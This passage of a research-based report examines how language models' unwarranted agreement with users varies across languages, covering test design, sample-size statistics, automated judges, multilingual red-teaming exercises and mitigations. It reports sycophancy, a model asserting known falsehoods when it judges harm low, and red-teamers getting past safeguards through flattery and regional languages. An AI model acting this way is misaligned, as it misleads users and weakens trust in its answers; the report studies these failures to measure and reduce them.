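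The second experiment assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of the chatbot. Some versions had a human name, used emoji and informal language, and varied their response times. Others were warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The remaining versions had both sets of features or neither. Across all six countries, people wrote more to the version with both than to the one with neither, but they didn't entrust it with more points in a game that measured trust. The humanlike features also had no significant effect on how intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed, so a chatbot's manner can change how people use it without changing their opinion of its abilities.

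The results for individual countries are less certain. Brazilians reported more trust in the more humanlike chatbots and more interest in using them again. Japanese participants reported less of both with the version that had a humanlike design but little warmth, so this isn't evidence that they dislike warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country. Six outcomes, six countries and three comparisons make 108 estimates, of which about five would look significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They also kept the conversations to harmless everyday subjects such as food, so the experiments don't show how people in these countries would want a chatbot to tell them that their plan is bad.

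## How to test a model for unequal agreement before release

A developer can measure unequal agreement before release by giving a model true and false claims in several languages and counting how often it agrees with each kind. It is harder to rule out other explanations for a gap between languages, such as mistranslated claims, too few claims or scoring errors.

### Choosing the languages and writing the items

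A developer can sensibly choose the first languages by number of users, but the most widely used languages also tend to have the most training text. The developer should also add languages in which mistakes would do the most damage, such as Khmer if a health service plans to use the model in Cambodian clinics. An official list of supported languages is a poor guide, because models also reply in languages that aren't on it. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two models in ten languages, although one officially supports only English.

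Each test item needs a known answer, and the user should be wrong in half of them. One way is to write items in pairs that differ in one detail. In one item, a user spends €14 on each meal kit, sells it for €12, and claims to make money on every box. In the other, the user sells it for €17. The model should agree only with the second user. The items where the user is wrong give the unwarranted agreement rate, and the items where the user is right show whether the model keeps that rate low by contradicting everyone.

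The user in the test items should state the claim as their own opinion, and in some items the user should object to an answer the model got right. Moral disputes have no agreed answer, so the developer can present the same dispute from each party's side, as Cheng and colleagues did with forum posts.

The developer should also ask each question neutrally to measure the model's competence, as Pokharel and Agrawal did. If a gap in agreement between Hausa and English disappears on the questions the model answered correctly in both languages, the model probably lacks knowledge in Hausa.

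### Literal and local versions

A literal translation keeps the items comparable, but the right answer can change even when the translation is accurate. One prompt in the test by Vij and colleagues depended on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* being under copyright. The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese replies applied Canadian law, under which Eliot's copyrights expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer described a violation. In a test of agreement, a change like this would make a user's false claim true, and the scorer would count correct agreement as a fault.

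A translated test also leaves out anything its original writers didn't think of. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a test of cultural bias by IMDA, Singapore's digital development agency. IMDA first asked experts from nine countries which biases mattered most there. The Indian experts named caste, which a test written for Americans would probably omit.

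The developer therefore needs a second set of items that native speakers write, following the same instructions on subject, difficulty and how often the user is wrong. These items sound natural but are harder to compare, because the false claims may be subtler in one language than in another. If a gap appears only in the translated items, the translation is the most likely cause. If it appears only in the items native speakers wrote, their natural phrasing may make the model more likely to agree, or their claims may be harder. The neutral questions help distinguish these two explanations.

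At least two native speakers should check each item without seeing the English. They should write down what the user claims, how certain and polite the user sounds, and whether the claim is true where the user lives, not just judge whether the translation reads well. This check would have revealed the missing question in the Spanish prompt from Aldahlawi and colleagues' study. The checkers should also know which country the item is intended for. The Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, but the reviewers judged the replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

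### Repeating each prompt

Because models choose their words partly at random, the developer should collect several replies to each prompt, each in a new conversation and with the settings customers will get. Vij and colleagues ran the test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and found the results consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis. They still recommend several runs in every language.

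Repeated replies make the result for each prompt more precise, but they can't replace additional prompts. If *n* prompts get *k* replies each, and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, the replies are worth about

*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 293 prompts, five replies each and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 1,465 / 4.2, or about 349. A developer who treats all 1,465 replies as independent will report confidence intervals half as wide as they should be.

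### How many items a test needs

Suppose a model wrongly agrees with users 20% of the time in English and 30% in Hindi. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists and to want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the number of independent items per language is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

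For rates of 0.20 and 0.30, the required sample size is [1.96 × 0.612 + 0.84 × 0.608]² / 0.01, or about 293 items per language. The user must be wrong in all of these, so a test with equal numbers of items where the user is right and wrong needs about 586 per language. The estimate is still rough at this size. If the observed rates are 20% and 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 3 to 17 percentage points.

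Many published comparisons are small. For *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) used DeepL to translate a test of stereotyping into four languages and gave GPT-4 the first 100 items on each topic. On gender questions where the context settled the answer, the bias score was 0.60 in Arabic and 0.53 in English, which means that about 80% and 76.5% of the definite answers matched the stereotype. With at most 100 answers per language, the confidence interval for the difference between those percentages runs from about −8 to 15 points, so the data don't show whether GPT-4 was more biased in Arabic or English.

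Translated items can reduce the number needed, because each one appears in both languages. Some false claims fool a model in any language and others fool it in none, and comparing each item with its own translation removes this variation. Only the items with different results in the two languages provide evidence of a gap. If *ψ* is their share and *d* is the gap, the required number is

*n* = [1.96 √*ψ* + 0.84 √(*ψ* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

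Suppose the model wrongly agrees only in Hindi on 15% of items, only in English on 5%, and in both languages on 15%. The rates are again 30% for Hindi and 20% for English, but *ψ* is 0.20, so about 155 items are enough. If the results in the two languages were unrelated, *ψ* would be 0.38 and pairing would not reduce the number of items needed. Locally written items have no counterparts in the other language, so a test that uses them needs the full 293.

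Testing many languages further increases the number of items needed. Twenty languages form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Even if the model treated all of them alike, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce a false gap in 9 or 10 pairs on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The table shows how many unpaired items per language are then needed to detect a rise from 20% to 30%.

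| Comparisons | Level for each comparison | Items per language |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of languages | 5% | 293 |
| English with each of 19 others | 0.26% | 554 |
| All 190 pairs among 20 languages | 0.026% | 754 |

Holm's method gives the same protection and detects somewhat more. A developer can also save items by deciding in advance which comparisons matter.

A test that finds no significant gap doesn't show that the model agrees equally often in both languages. With 60 items per language and observed agreement rates of 20% and 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −5 to 25 points, so a developer could pass by using too few items. It is safer to set the largest acceptable gap beforehand and require the whole interval to lie below it. If both true rates are 20% and the limit is 10 points, about 250 unpaired items per language give an 80% chance of passing.

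### Scoring the replies

Scorers should record whether a reply agrees with the user separately from its tone, so that a polite correction still counts as a correction. They also need separate labels for replies that take no position and replies that are unusable. In Vij and colleagues' test, models mixed languages in every language except English and French, and produced more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. If scorers drop unusable replies, they should report how many, since a high number is itself a sign of bad service.

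A test of 20 languages with 586 items each and five replies per item produces 58,600 replies. Few developers will pay people to read them all, so most will use another language model as a judge to label them. The judge may be less accurate in some languages than in others.

Vij and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with people. Their judge, which decided whether replies to risky requests were acceptable, differed from human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The other four languages, including English, were at or below 5%. Japanese has plenty of text online, so a judge may be unreliable even in a high-resource language. Some of the mismatches may be human errors, since most languages had few annotators and some annotators changed their minds on a second reading.

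The judge's most common mistake was accepting a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. A judge of agreement could make the same mistake with a reply that opens with a doubt and then endorses the plan. It could also miss indirect disagreement. The annotators found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, and a judge used to blunt English refusals may not recognise them.

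A judge that makes more mistakes in one language can create a gap that isn't there. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with 20% of users in both English and Telugu. The judge labels every English reply correctly, but in Telugu it mislabels 15% of the agreeing replies and 15% of the others. Out of 100 Telugu replies, it will correctly count 17 of the 20 that agree and wrongly count 12 of the 80 that don't, giving a rate of 29%. The developer would see a nine-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors. If the judge still mislabelled 15% of all Telugu replies but always made the same kind of error, the measured rate could be as low as 5% or as high as 35%.

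With human labels, the developer can correct for this. If *s* is the share of agreeing replies that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as agreement, then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In Telugu this gives (0.29 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.20. To estimate *s* and *f*, native speakers have to label a random sample of replies in every language. A sample of 200 is modest and would contain only about 40 cases of agreement, so it helps to label more of those. The final confidence interval should include the uncertainty in both estimates.

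### How consistent automatic judges are

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected more than a million scores from four judges in 27 languages. Most of the texts were references written by people, which should score well in any language. On translations, average scores differed by at most 0.13 points on a five-point scale among high-resource languages, but by as much as 1.60 points among low-resource languages.

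The contrast between the low-resource and high-resource groups is probably smaller than it looks. One of the translation datasets contains machine translations that really do vary in quality between African languages. Without that dataset, language explains 3% of the variation in translation scores instead of 32.5%. The low-resource group also has 18 languages, compared with four in the high-resource group, and a larger group will usually have a wider range. On summaries, the two groups' ranges were close, at 0.51 and 0.41 points.

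The same study gives stronger evidence that a judge's set-up can distort a comparison. When the researchers translated the judge's instructions into the language of the text, Google's Gemma 3 gave scores that were 0.83 points higher on average, while Cohere's Aya Expanse gave scores that were 0.32 points lower, and 2.16 points lower in Yoruba. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor wording may explain part of these changes. Still, two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they chose different judges.

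Mehrabi and colleagues also cite Fu and Liu (2025), who had five judges score parallel texts in 25 languages. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa and found an average of about 0.3, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the texts deserve the same score. If a judge calls 95% of texts good in each of two languages and gives matching verdicts on 91%, kappa is only about 0.05, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. This could partly explain Fu and Liu's low figure.

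A judge can also be similarly accurate in two languages but have different weaknesses in each. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a small version of Qwen 2.5, which was right 83.5% of the time in Hindi and 81.5% in English. Its susceptibility to longer replies, however, was 0.250 in Hindi and 0.075 in English. The study's design implies that these figures represent 10 and 3 of 40 comparisons. These came from only ten reference texts per language, so the difference needs a larger test. If the difference is real, long and flattering replies could mislead this judge more often in Hindi.

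Researchers often don't check an automatic judge in every language where they use it, so they can miss such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automatic judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human judgments only in English. Fifteen papers relied on a single family of models.

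Combining verdicts across languages cannot reliably replace human labels. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that voting across languages was unstable and sometimes did worse than the original judge, whereas training a judge to score the same content alike in every language made it more consistent and more accurate. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. In Mehrabi and colleagues' study, asking judges to reason step by step gave the most even scores across languages, but giving them an expert role gave the closest match with human ratings.

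### What to compare each language with

A developer could compare every language with the one that has the lowest rate of unwarranted agreement, rather than with English. English is the usual baseline because most tests start there, but a model can perform worst in English, as Qwen did under pressure. The lowest rate is a standard the model has already met in at least one language.

Chance will make the best language look better than it is. If the model's true rate of agreeing with users who are wrong is 20% in all 20 languages, and each language has 293 items, the lowest observed rate will be about 16% on average. The typical language will then seem about four points worse than the best one. The developer can avoid this by using half the items to find the best language and the other half to measure the gaps. The model should also agree often with users who are right in the best language,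 since otherwise that language may rank best only because the model disagrees more with everyone.

For advice and manner, native speakers' own judgements are a better baseline. Speakers can answer the same requests themselves, or say which verdict and how much warmth they think is right. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) shows why a human baseline is appealing and why choosing one is difficult. The researchers told each of six models that it had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had the model rate the candidate on a 100-item personality questionnaire. Each model did this 400 times per sex in each of four languages.

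The researchers compared the ratings with sex differences in how people described themselves on the same questionnaire. The table shows the results for emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The figures are Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average ratings of women and men divided by the average standard deviation of the two groups.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
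|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| People's self-reports | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |

In Korean, Claude attributed a difference between women and men five times as large as the one Koreans report about themselves. GPT-5.2's Korean figure was 0.93, about half its English figure, close to the American self-reports and more than twice the Korean ones. GPT-5.2 would therefore appear to stereotype less in Korean if a developer used English as the baseline, but too much if they used Korean self-reports.

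Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the human figures aren't directly equivalent. People were describing themselves, whom they know well, whereas the models had to guess about a stranger from one fact. The standard deviations also reflect real personality differences among people, but only randomness in the answers across 400 runs of one model. If women's and men's averages differ by 0.2 points, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a *d* of 0.4, and one of 0.1 gives a *d* of 2. A model whose answers vary little could therefore seem to stereotype five times as much as people while showing the same difference in points. The direction of Claude's Korean result is more secure, because all 16 emotionality items pointed the same way.

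It is also doubtful that a model should match the human figure. An employer shouldn't assume that a new hire is anxious just because women in her country report more anxiety on average. On this view, DeepSeek's near-zero result in Chinese is better than a match. Choi and colleagues describe how models compare with people but don't say which norm a model should follow. A human baseline for agreement raises the same issue, since native speakers may flatter each other too. Their judgement is most useful on how a reply should sound and whether its criticism is clear, but it doesn't determine whether a claim is true.

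Averages can hide differences that matter to users. Syn-Pro, a model built for the Japanese market, came close to the Japanese self-reports overall, but only because it overstated the difference in sentimentality and understated those in fearfulness and anxiety. A model could have equal agreement rates in two languages while giving in to users more often about medicine in one and about recipes in the other. Testers should therefore also report results by topic, at least for the riskiest topics.

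### What laboratories and governments publish

Developers of large models usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that output quality varies by language. Its section on multilingual performance covers two benchmarks, GMMLU and MILU. Both use exam-style questions, so they measure competence. A model could do well on them in Hindi and still give in to a Hindi speaker who is wrong.

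The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a developer instructs it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. The card's summary gives this finding for the model as a whole. Running the same test in each language would be much closer to an audit of agreement than another exam would. Anthropic has since released the next version, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as better at coding, reasoning and vision.

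Governments have run larger multilingual tests, but of safeguards and bias rather than agreement. Singapore led one of these, a joint exercise of AI safety institutes and government offices described by Vij and colleagues. The participants started with 699 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They translated the full set into most of the languages and part of it into the others. Native speakers checked the translations and labelled the replies of Mistral Large and Gemma 2. On average, 85% of one model's replies and 74% of the other's were acceptable.

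Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though most languages scored within 10 to 15 points of English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points. The team attributes more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies, which suggests that inconsistent annotators don't explain most of them.

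In late 2024, Singapore ran a red teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad replies from a model. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries took part in person, and 308 people took part online. They questioned four models as ordinary users would, in English and in regional languages, and looked for cultural stereotypes. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were especially effective at drawing out stereotypes. Answering such a question is close to sycophancy, since the model accepts a premise it should challenge.

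Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successful attempts, compared with 30.6% for English. These shares don't show how often attempts succeeded in each language. Safeguards that were equally strong in both could produce the same split if participants made 2.3 times as many attempts in their own languages. IMDA acknowledges that the participants' language skills influenced the result. Trained annotators accepted only 1,335 (60%) of the 2,209 replies that the experts had flagged in person, so even people who know a culture well may disagree about what counts as a fault.

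Later exercises moved to other risks. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) lists AI agents as the subject of the next joint test. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second challenge, in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether applications leak private data. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages, and participants could often exploit a chatbot's helpfulness to get past its safeguards. The industry guidance in Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) similarly covers testing for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

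## Reducing the gap and running the system responsibly

A developer who finds a gap can add an instruction to the prompt, retrain how the model responds to users, or train it further on the affected language. Each option takes more work than the one before. The easier ones work best when the model has already learned the right answer. If none of them works well enough, the developer has to limit what the system does in that language.

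### Four added instructions

Pokharel and Agrawal tested four instructions on the three models, six languages and four kinds of challenge from their main experiment. One told the model to answer from what it knew was correct and not to change its answer simply because someone disagreed. Another told it to reason step by step for two or three sentences, and a third told it to do this reasoning in English, whatever the user's language.

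The fourth instruction was meant to make the model judge the question as if for a third party, but it told the model that others thought the answer might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, without explaining. This is one more challenge to the answer, so the poor results are weak evidence about third-person framing.

The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers, averaged across the six languages, and how each instruction changed that rate in percentage points.

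| Model and test | No instruction | Order not to give in | "Third person" | Step by step | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 49% | +4 | +2 | −22 | −23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Global-MMLU | 64% | −4 | +14 | −28 | −23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 35% | −13 | −19 | −25 | −27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Global-MMLU | 42% | −26 | −11 | −33 | −34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 21% | −16 | −5 | −15 | −18 |
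| GPT-5.4 mini, Global-MMLU | 23% | −14 | 0 | −13 | −16 |

Both reasoning instructions helped every model, while the direct order did little for Llama. Reasoning in English worked best in five of the six rows, but its average advantage over ordinary step-by-step reasoning is less than one point, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning itself rather than from using English. Even with the best instruction, Llama abandoned 26% of its correct answers on one test and 36% on the other, compared with 3% and 7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

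The paper also uses its matrix of competence and deference to break the results down by type of failure. Reasoning in English reduced true sycophancy by 31 points and uninformed deference by 23, and step-by-step reasoning had almost the same effect. The direct order reduced them by 14 and 12 points, and the "third-person" instruction by 4 and 7.

These figures are hard to interpret because the same breakdown includes a 19-point fall for robust trials, in which the model by definition hadn't changed its answer. Perhaps the team assigned a type to each question rather than to each challenge. Reducing uninformed deference also has a drawback, since many of the answer changes of that type ended on the right answer.

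Matching the instruction to the type of failure improved on the best single instruction by at most 0.39 points. It also isn't possible in a deployed assistant, because it depends on knowing whether the first answer was right. Choosing one instruction per model makes more sense. The developer should then test that instruction in each language, because the published averages don't show whether the gap between languages narrowed, and they cover only six languages, all high-resource.

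### What reasoning in English may cost

When GPT-5.4 mini was told to reason in English, its accuracy before any challenge rose from 79.5% to 87.8% on Global-MMLU but slipped from 77.0% to 76.2% on TruthfulQA. The instruction can therefore make the model more accurate as well as firmer when challenged, at least on exam questions. Pokharel and Agrawal did not run this check with reasoning in the user's own language, so some of the gain may not come from using English.

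*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) likewise found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question. But it also found that models sometimes mistranslate the question into English, and so make errors they would probably have avoided in the original language.

In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose whether to reason in English or another language for each question. Each model reasoned about the same question in both languages, and the team trained it on the attempt that produced the better answer, without adding outside knowledge. On a test about the cultures of 45 regions, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.6%. The models also recalled cultural facts more accurately while reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, the share of recalled facts that were correct rose from 46% to 57%.

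The team concludes that thinking in a culture's own language keeps its advantage as models grow, but the team's evidence is mixed. The net benefit of switching languages stayed fairly stable across model sizes, while the largest model gained only 0.7 points overall on each of the two cultural tests.

A developer could reasonably have a model reason in English about a drug dose and in Hindi about what a diabetic can eat during a religious fast. This choice may not be available in weaker languages. Before the extra training, Qwen3-32B wrote its final answer in Swahili for only 64% of Swahili maths problems, and the smallest version did so for 26%. A user who can't read English also gains nothing from English reasoning shown in the reply, so the developer would have to hide or translate it.

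### Training a model to choose between agreeing, countering and asking

An instruction has to compete with habits from training, so developers may prefer to change the habits. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, trained models to choose an action before writing each reply. The model can go along with the user and answer, counter the user's claim, or ask a clarifying question. During training, a simulated user either asked a neutral question or hinted at a wrong answer, and each conversation earned a reward:

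reward = *η* × accuracy − *α* × questions asked − *β* × needless contradictions − *γ* × agreement with the misleading hint.

The four weights set the priorities. Accuracy counts only where a right answer exists, and a contradiction counts as needless when the user gave no misleading hint. If someone insists that selling a meal kit for €12 makes money when it costs €14, agreeing loses the accuracy reward and incurs a penalty of *γ*, while contradicting them incurs no penalty. Asking whether the €14 includes delivery incurs a penalty of *α*.

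For each setting, the team sampled 64 conversations, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and trained the model on the best conversation that followed that sequence. Another component learned to predict suitable weights from the user's message, so nobody has to set them by hand for each conversation.

The team then compared Llama 3 8B's responses to the same misleading questions in English and four other languages.

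| Languages compared | Same action, before | Same action, after | Sycophantic, before | Sycophantic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Italian | 34% | 88% | 78% | 12% |
| English and Spanish | 31% | 85% | 82% | 15% |
| English and Chinese | 22% | 79% | 85% | 18% |
| English and Swahili | 15% | 68% | 91% | 24% |
| All five | 5% | 52% | 65% | 8% |

Sycophancy fell steeply in every language, but the rate for Swahili was still twice that for Italian. Because the team had added 600 training examples in these four languages, the result doesn't show whether English training carries over. It is still encouraging, because a developer could collect 600 examples even for a language with little text online.

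The size of the overall improvement is uncertain because two of the paper's measures conflict. On one exam test, Llama's share of sycophantic answers fell from 44% to 12%, which means that training corrected at least 73% of them. The same calculation gives at least 67% on each of the other five tests, yet the paper reports an average correction rate of 53.7% for Llama. The average rates reported for Qwen3 8B (36.2%) and Gemma 3 12B (29.8%) conflict with their test results in the same way.

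For all three models, the learned policy did best, followed by ordinary preference training. Step-by-step prompting came well behind, with correction rates of 10% to 24%. Prompting looks much weaker here than in Pokharel and Agrawal's test, perhaps because these users hinted at a specific wrong answer instead of just objecting.

The evaluation included neutral and misleading users but none who stated a correct belief, so it can't show whether the models became too ready to contradict people.

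*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a cleaner test of transfer. It trained Qwen 2.5 7B against sycophancy using only English data, and the model's average sycophancy rate on Chinese translations of the test questions fell from 97.5% to 75.2%. The rate fell most on political questions (98.4% to 62.3%) and least on philosophical ones (95.5% to 83.2%). English training helps in Chinese, but a model that is still sycophantic about three times out of four also needs training in Chinese.

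### Keeping answers consistent for the same user

Preference training can also target the differences between languages directly. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, define cross-lingual cultural inconsistency as a change in the meaning of a model's answer when only the language changes. If *M*(*u*, *x*, *l*) is the answer to question *x* from a user with identity *u* in language *l*, the model is inconsistent when

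*M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₁) ≠ *M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₂)

for some pair of languages. In their example, a user who has said they are British asks about literature and hears about Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish.

To reduce the gap, the team trained each model on its own answers. They asked it multiple-choice questions in eight languages about everyday life and took its most common answer to each question as the consensus, provided that at least two languages shared that answer and no other answer tied with it. They then used preference training to teach the model to prefer the consensus in every language over the answer it had given, or over a random alternative if it had already given the consensus answer.

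The researchers measured agreement between languages with a version of Fleiss' kappa that counts every unusable answer as a disagreement. When the prompt stated no identity, training raised kappa from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen 2.5 3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B. But the definition assumes that the user's identity is known, and when the prompt stated a nationality, training raised kappa by 0.05 to 0.09 over the prompt alone.

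A model could answer consistently and still not suit the user, for example by giving a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages. The researchers therefore checked how often the answer matched the stated nationality. Training changed this match rate little for Qwen and Gemma, but Llama's fell from 49.9% to 43.1%, and its accuracy on questions about the training countries' cultures fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. A softer form of consensus recovered most of the loss.

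*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) describes the same trade-off more generally. Bringing a model's languages closer helps it share universal facts between them but also erases some answers that should differ. Resck and colleagues recommend their method only where an explicit identity determines which culture the answer should fit. This loss isn't inevitable, though. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) used a related method on Llama 3.1 8B and raised its accuracy on cultural questions in English from 53.6% to 58.9%.

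Neither consensus method was tested for its effect on sycophancy. In principle, similar training could teach a model to give the same verdict on a business plan in Hindi and Russian. But if a model flatters the user in five languages out of eight, consensus training would spread the flattery to the other three. When developers know the right verdict, they should train on that instead.

### Better data and tokenizers

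None of this teaches a model what it doesn't know. The model needs more training text in the language to learn that, and perhaps a tokenizer that breaks the language's words into fewer pieces. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gnani.AI did both for eight Indian languages, starting from an Nvidia model.

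The team added 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary, which cut tokenizer fertility from an average of 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18, and then trained the model on about 1.27 trillion more tokens using 256 processors. The model's score on an exam-style test in Indian languages rose from 40.6 to 53.5, but its English scores fell from 78.5 to 75.1 on one test and from 64.8 to 55.4 on a harder one. The team didn't train a comparison model with the old tokenizer, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the new tokenizer and how much from the additional text.

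When Gnani.AI first tried adding new vocabulary, its English scores fell almost to chance, a failure like the one that made Sarvam AI give up on the approach. The team found that a training setting kept changing the old vocabulary, which should have stayed fixed. Scores recovered after the team corrected the setting and added some English text. Sarvam AI's failure may therefore have come from its procedure, though the two problems could have had different causes.

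Shah and Singh argue that a poor tokenizer limits how safe a model can be in a language, regardless of later training. Sarvam-M's results in Indian languages are evidence against this.

Hindi has less to gain from such work than many languages. In Gnani.AI's model, its fertility fell by only 19%, from 2.05 to 1.66, while Gujarati's fell by 47%. In a smaller trial with 120 billion training tokens, the exam score rose by 14.4 points in Kannada but fell slightly in Hindi. A tokenizer built for Hindi alone can lower fertility further. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) added 25,600 Hindi pieces to the same Nvidia model and cut fertility from 1.95 to 1.25, though on a different collection of text.

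Khmer is a stronger case for a new vocabulary. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) found that existing multilingual tokenizers split Khmer words into long sequences of pieces, so its team extended the vocabulary before further training. More text alone doesn't always help. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), increasing the share of Nepali text used to build a tokenizer left its fertility unchanged, because an earlier processing step was the limit. The team examined that step and the ones around it in an afternoon, after spending much longer on a fruitless search for more Nepali text.

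Later training can undo some of these gains. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gnani.AI then rewarded its model for solving tasks with checkable answers, without requiring it to reply in the user's language. On one test of reading comprehension in Indian languages, the share of questions it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A reward for using the right language fixed this in an unreleased experimental version.

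Rated replies are scarce too, and developers often fill the gap by translating English ones. *CAPO* (2025) warns that translated preference data can carry over the source language's biases, which may not match what speakers of the other language prefer. A few hundred judgements by native speakers may be more useful than thousands of translated ones, especially for a model's manner. None of these projects on text and tokenizers measured agreement with users, so their effect on sycophancy is still unknown.

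### Operating a model that is weaker in some languages

People keep using a system while it is being retrained. Companies already release products language by language. Google opened its chatbot Bard in English in March 2023, added Japanese and Korean in May, and reached more than 40 languages in July. Making each release depend on the rate of unwarranted agreement in that language is only a proposal. A developer would set a maximum for that rate in advance, along with a minimum rate of agreement with users who are right. An assistant that failed in Khmer could still translate letters or explain a form in that language, while declining to advise on medicines.

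Warnings about poorly tested languages are mostly written for developers. In its documentation for Llama 3.1, Meta lists eight supported languages, including Hindi but not Khmer, and strongly discourages using the model for conversation in others without further fine-tuning and controls. Someone who chats with a product built on Llama never sees this. One proposal is to warn users in their own language, but the warning would have to be specific to be useful. "This assistant often fails to correct mistakes about medicines in Khmer" gives a patient a reason to ask a pharmacist, which "quality may vary" does not. Even with a good warning, users would still have to work out which replies are wrong.

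ChatGPT already lets users choose a preset style and write standing instructions, so controls for directness are documented practice. Developers should ensure that such a setting changes only the model's manner. We propose testing any "friendly" setting separately in every language, because training for warmth can increase sycophancy.

OpenAI has described how ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to crisis lines. Extending **referral to a human** to other serious questions, such as whether to stop taking a medicine, would help most in the languages where the model is weakest. The topic should trigger the referral rather than the model's confidence, because a model may be confidently wrong. The person who takes the referral must also speak the user's language, since sending a Khmer speaker to an English helpline makes the service look safer than it is.

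Most chatbots let users rate or report a reply, but ratings are a poor way to detect flattery, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed. People whom a model has wrongly reassured have no reason to complain. A complaint form in each language the product offers, with staff who can read that language, would catch more cases. This is still only a proposal, and few complaints in Khmer might only mean that few people use the assistant in Khmer.

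**Monitoring after release** has more precedent. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and Anthropic studied Claude's values in real conversations. Testing the model on a fixed set of true and false claims in every language after each update would be simpler and would measure unwarranted agreement directly. Gnani.AI's experience supports repeating the test after each update, because one stage of training changed the language of most of its model's replies on a test while the model improved at mathematics and science.

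### What the law requires

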